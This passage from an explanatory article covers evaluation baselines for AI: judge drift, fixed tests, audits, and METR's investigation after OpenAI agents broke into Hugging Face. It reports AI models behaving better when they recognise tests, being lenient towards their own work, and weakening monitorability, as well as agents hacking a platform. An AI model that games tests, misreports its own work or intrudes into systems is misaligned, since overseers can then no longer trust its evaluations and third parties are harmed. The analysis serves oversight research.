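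An unchanged judge can also gradually stop agreeing with people because the cases have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. Suppose a shop sets up a judge when most customers ask about deliveries, and two years later most ask about a new subscription. The judge may still score the delivery questions well but score the subscription questions badly. Rewriting its instructions can help, but may also make it worse at cases it used to handle well.

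Anchors contain only the old kinds of case, so they won't reveal this second problem. The company also needs people to score a small random sample of recent work. Together, the three sets of scores narrow down the cause.

| Judge's scores on new work | Judge's scores on anchors | People's scores on new work | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall equally | Steady | The judge has become stricter |
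| Fall | Steady | Fall | The work has got worse or the tasks harder |
| Fall | Steady | Steady | The judge handles new kinds of case badly |
| Steady | Steady | Fall | The judge is missing a real decline |

The last row is the most dangerous because all the automatic checks look normal. Human scorers can drift too, so they should occasionally rescore some of the anchors without knowing which items are anchors.

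People are still needed when a second model checks the judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when models judge other models' judgements, they can increasingly agree with one another while moving away from human judgement. If all of them slightly prefer fluent writing to accurate writing, each layer of judging can strengthen that preference.

Replacing the judge with a newer model breaks the comparison with earlier scores. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Among Qwen3 models, only the step from the smallest to the next size up brought a reliable improvement, and successive releases of another company's model brought none. Combining repeated verdicts from the same judge added little when its errors were alike. A company should run the new judge alongside the old one for a while and check both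 against human judgments before assuming that the new one is better.

### Fixed tests that a model may recognise

Developers also use fixed baselines for the AI systems themselves, by giving every new version the same tests. They can keep the marking consistent too by using the same old judge model each time, as long as they have their own copy and don't depend on a supplier that may change or withdraw it.

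A fixed test can become too easy to be useful. Sion and April began with 20 established programming tasks, but their model solved 19, leaving almost nothing for the reviewers to find. The tasks may also have been in the model's training data. Scores near the top of the scale can't show whether a system is still improving, so a developer can add harder tests while keeping the old ones to catch a sudden loss of ability.

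Fixed examples can also make a reviewing model look better than it is. Khullar and colleagues found that the models were most lenient towards work they had just produced, and showed little or no leniency towards work from another model or a person. Developers usually test a reviewing model on stored examples that it did not produce, so it may pass every year and still be lenient towards its own work in daily use.

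A more basic problem is that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested than it does in real use. Developers who can't trust their tests have to rely more on watching what the model does in use, but that is getting harder too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), those tests indicate that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

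A model's ability to recognise tests could make a baseline misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of the tests in the first year, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 10 percent. If a later version recognises 90 percent of them, the measured rate falls to 1 percent, and the model appears ten times safer even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

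A model may behave normally even when it identifies a situation as a possible test, so this doesn't prove that the result is wrong. But the developer needs other evidence to confirm that a falling rate of bad behaviour on a fixed test reflects a real improvement. It can record how often each version's output mentions a possible test, and compare each version's test results with a sample of real use. If misbehaviour falls on the tests but not in the sample, the tests have probably stopped working as a baseline.

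### METR's six days at OpenAI

An AI company's own staff may be too used to its systems, or have too much to lose, to judge them freely. Outside assessors avoid some of these problems, but the company usually decides what they can see. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and this became one of the best-documented cases of outside assessment.

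METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, rather than the two originally planned. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it had compiled the data and pointed out that the data were incomplete. The final data set included about 1,300 full records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared.

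Three people reading for all six days would each have had to read about 72 of those records a day, and every record was extremely long. METR therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". It also says the data missed a small part of the relevant activity.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the assessors were to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July but says that nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The remit excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. An investigation covering one week can't show whether staff had gradually become used to smaller incidents beforehand.

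OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR protected itself by stating at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. That gives readers some assurance, though they still have to trust METR's view of what was important.

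METR took no payment, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the work, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff were aware while drafting the report that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

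A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, has, and suggested that the law should require it after serious enough incidents. METR, by contrast, considers the investigation an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI allowed more than it had to but kept powers that no accident investigator would let an airline keep.

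### Audit duties and the ten-year limit

The law requires less of AI developers than of companies that publish accounts. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Companies that sign a voluntary code the EU published in July 2025 should also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't itself require an audit. None of these rules limits how long the same assessor may serve. A developer can promise to do more, but it can also change its safety commitments later.

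Gaube and colleagues note that the Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. That duty concerns daily supervision, and a company could satisfy it with a reviewer who has monitored the same system for ten years.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks their services create for society. An auditor can't audit the same company under the Act for more than ten consecutive years. It also can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result.

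The ten-year limit matches the basic EU limit for financial auditors, but it is too early to know how well it works. The audit duty first applied to platforms in 2023, so the limit won't force any of them to change auditors until about 2033. Platforms and the AI systems that run them change much faster than most companies' accounts, and an auditor could accept many small changes in ten years. The Act sets no separate limit for the person who leads the audit, but a platform that wants a fresh look sooner could ask the audit firm to change the lead auditor every few years and to repeat some of the first year's tests unchanged.
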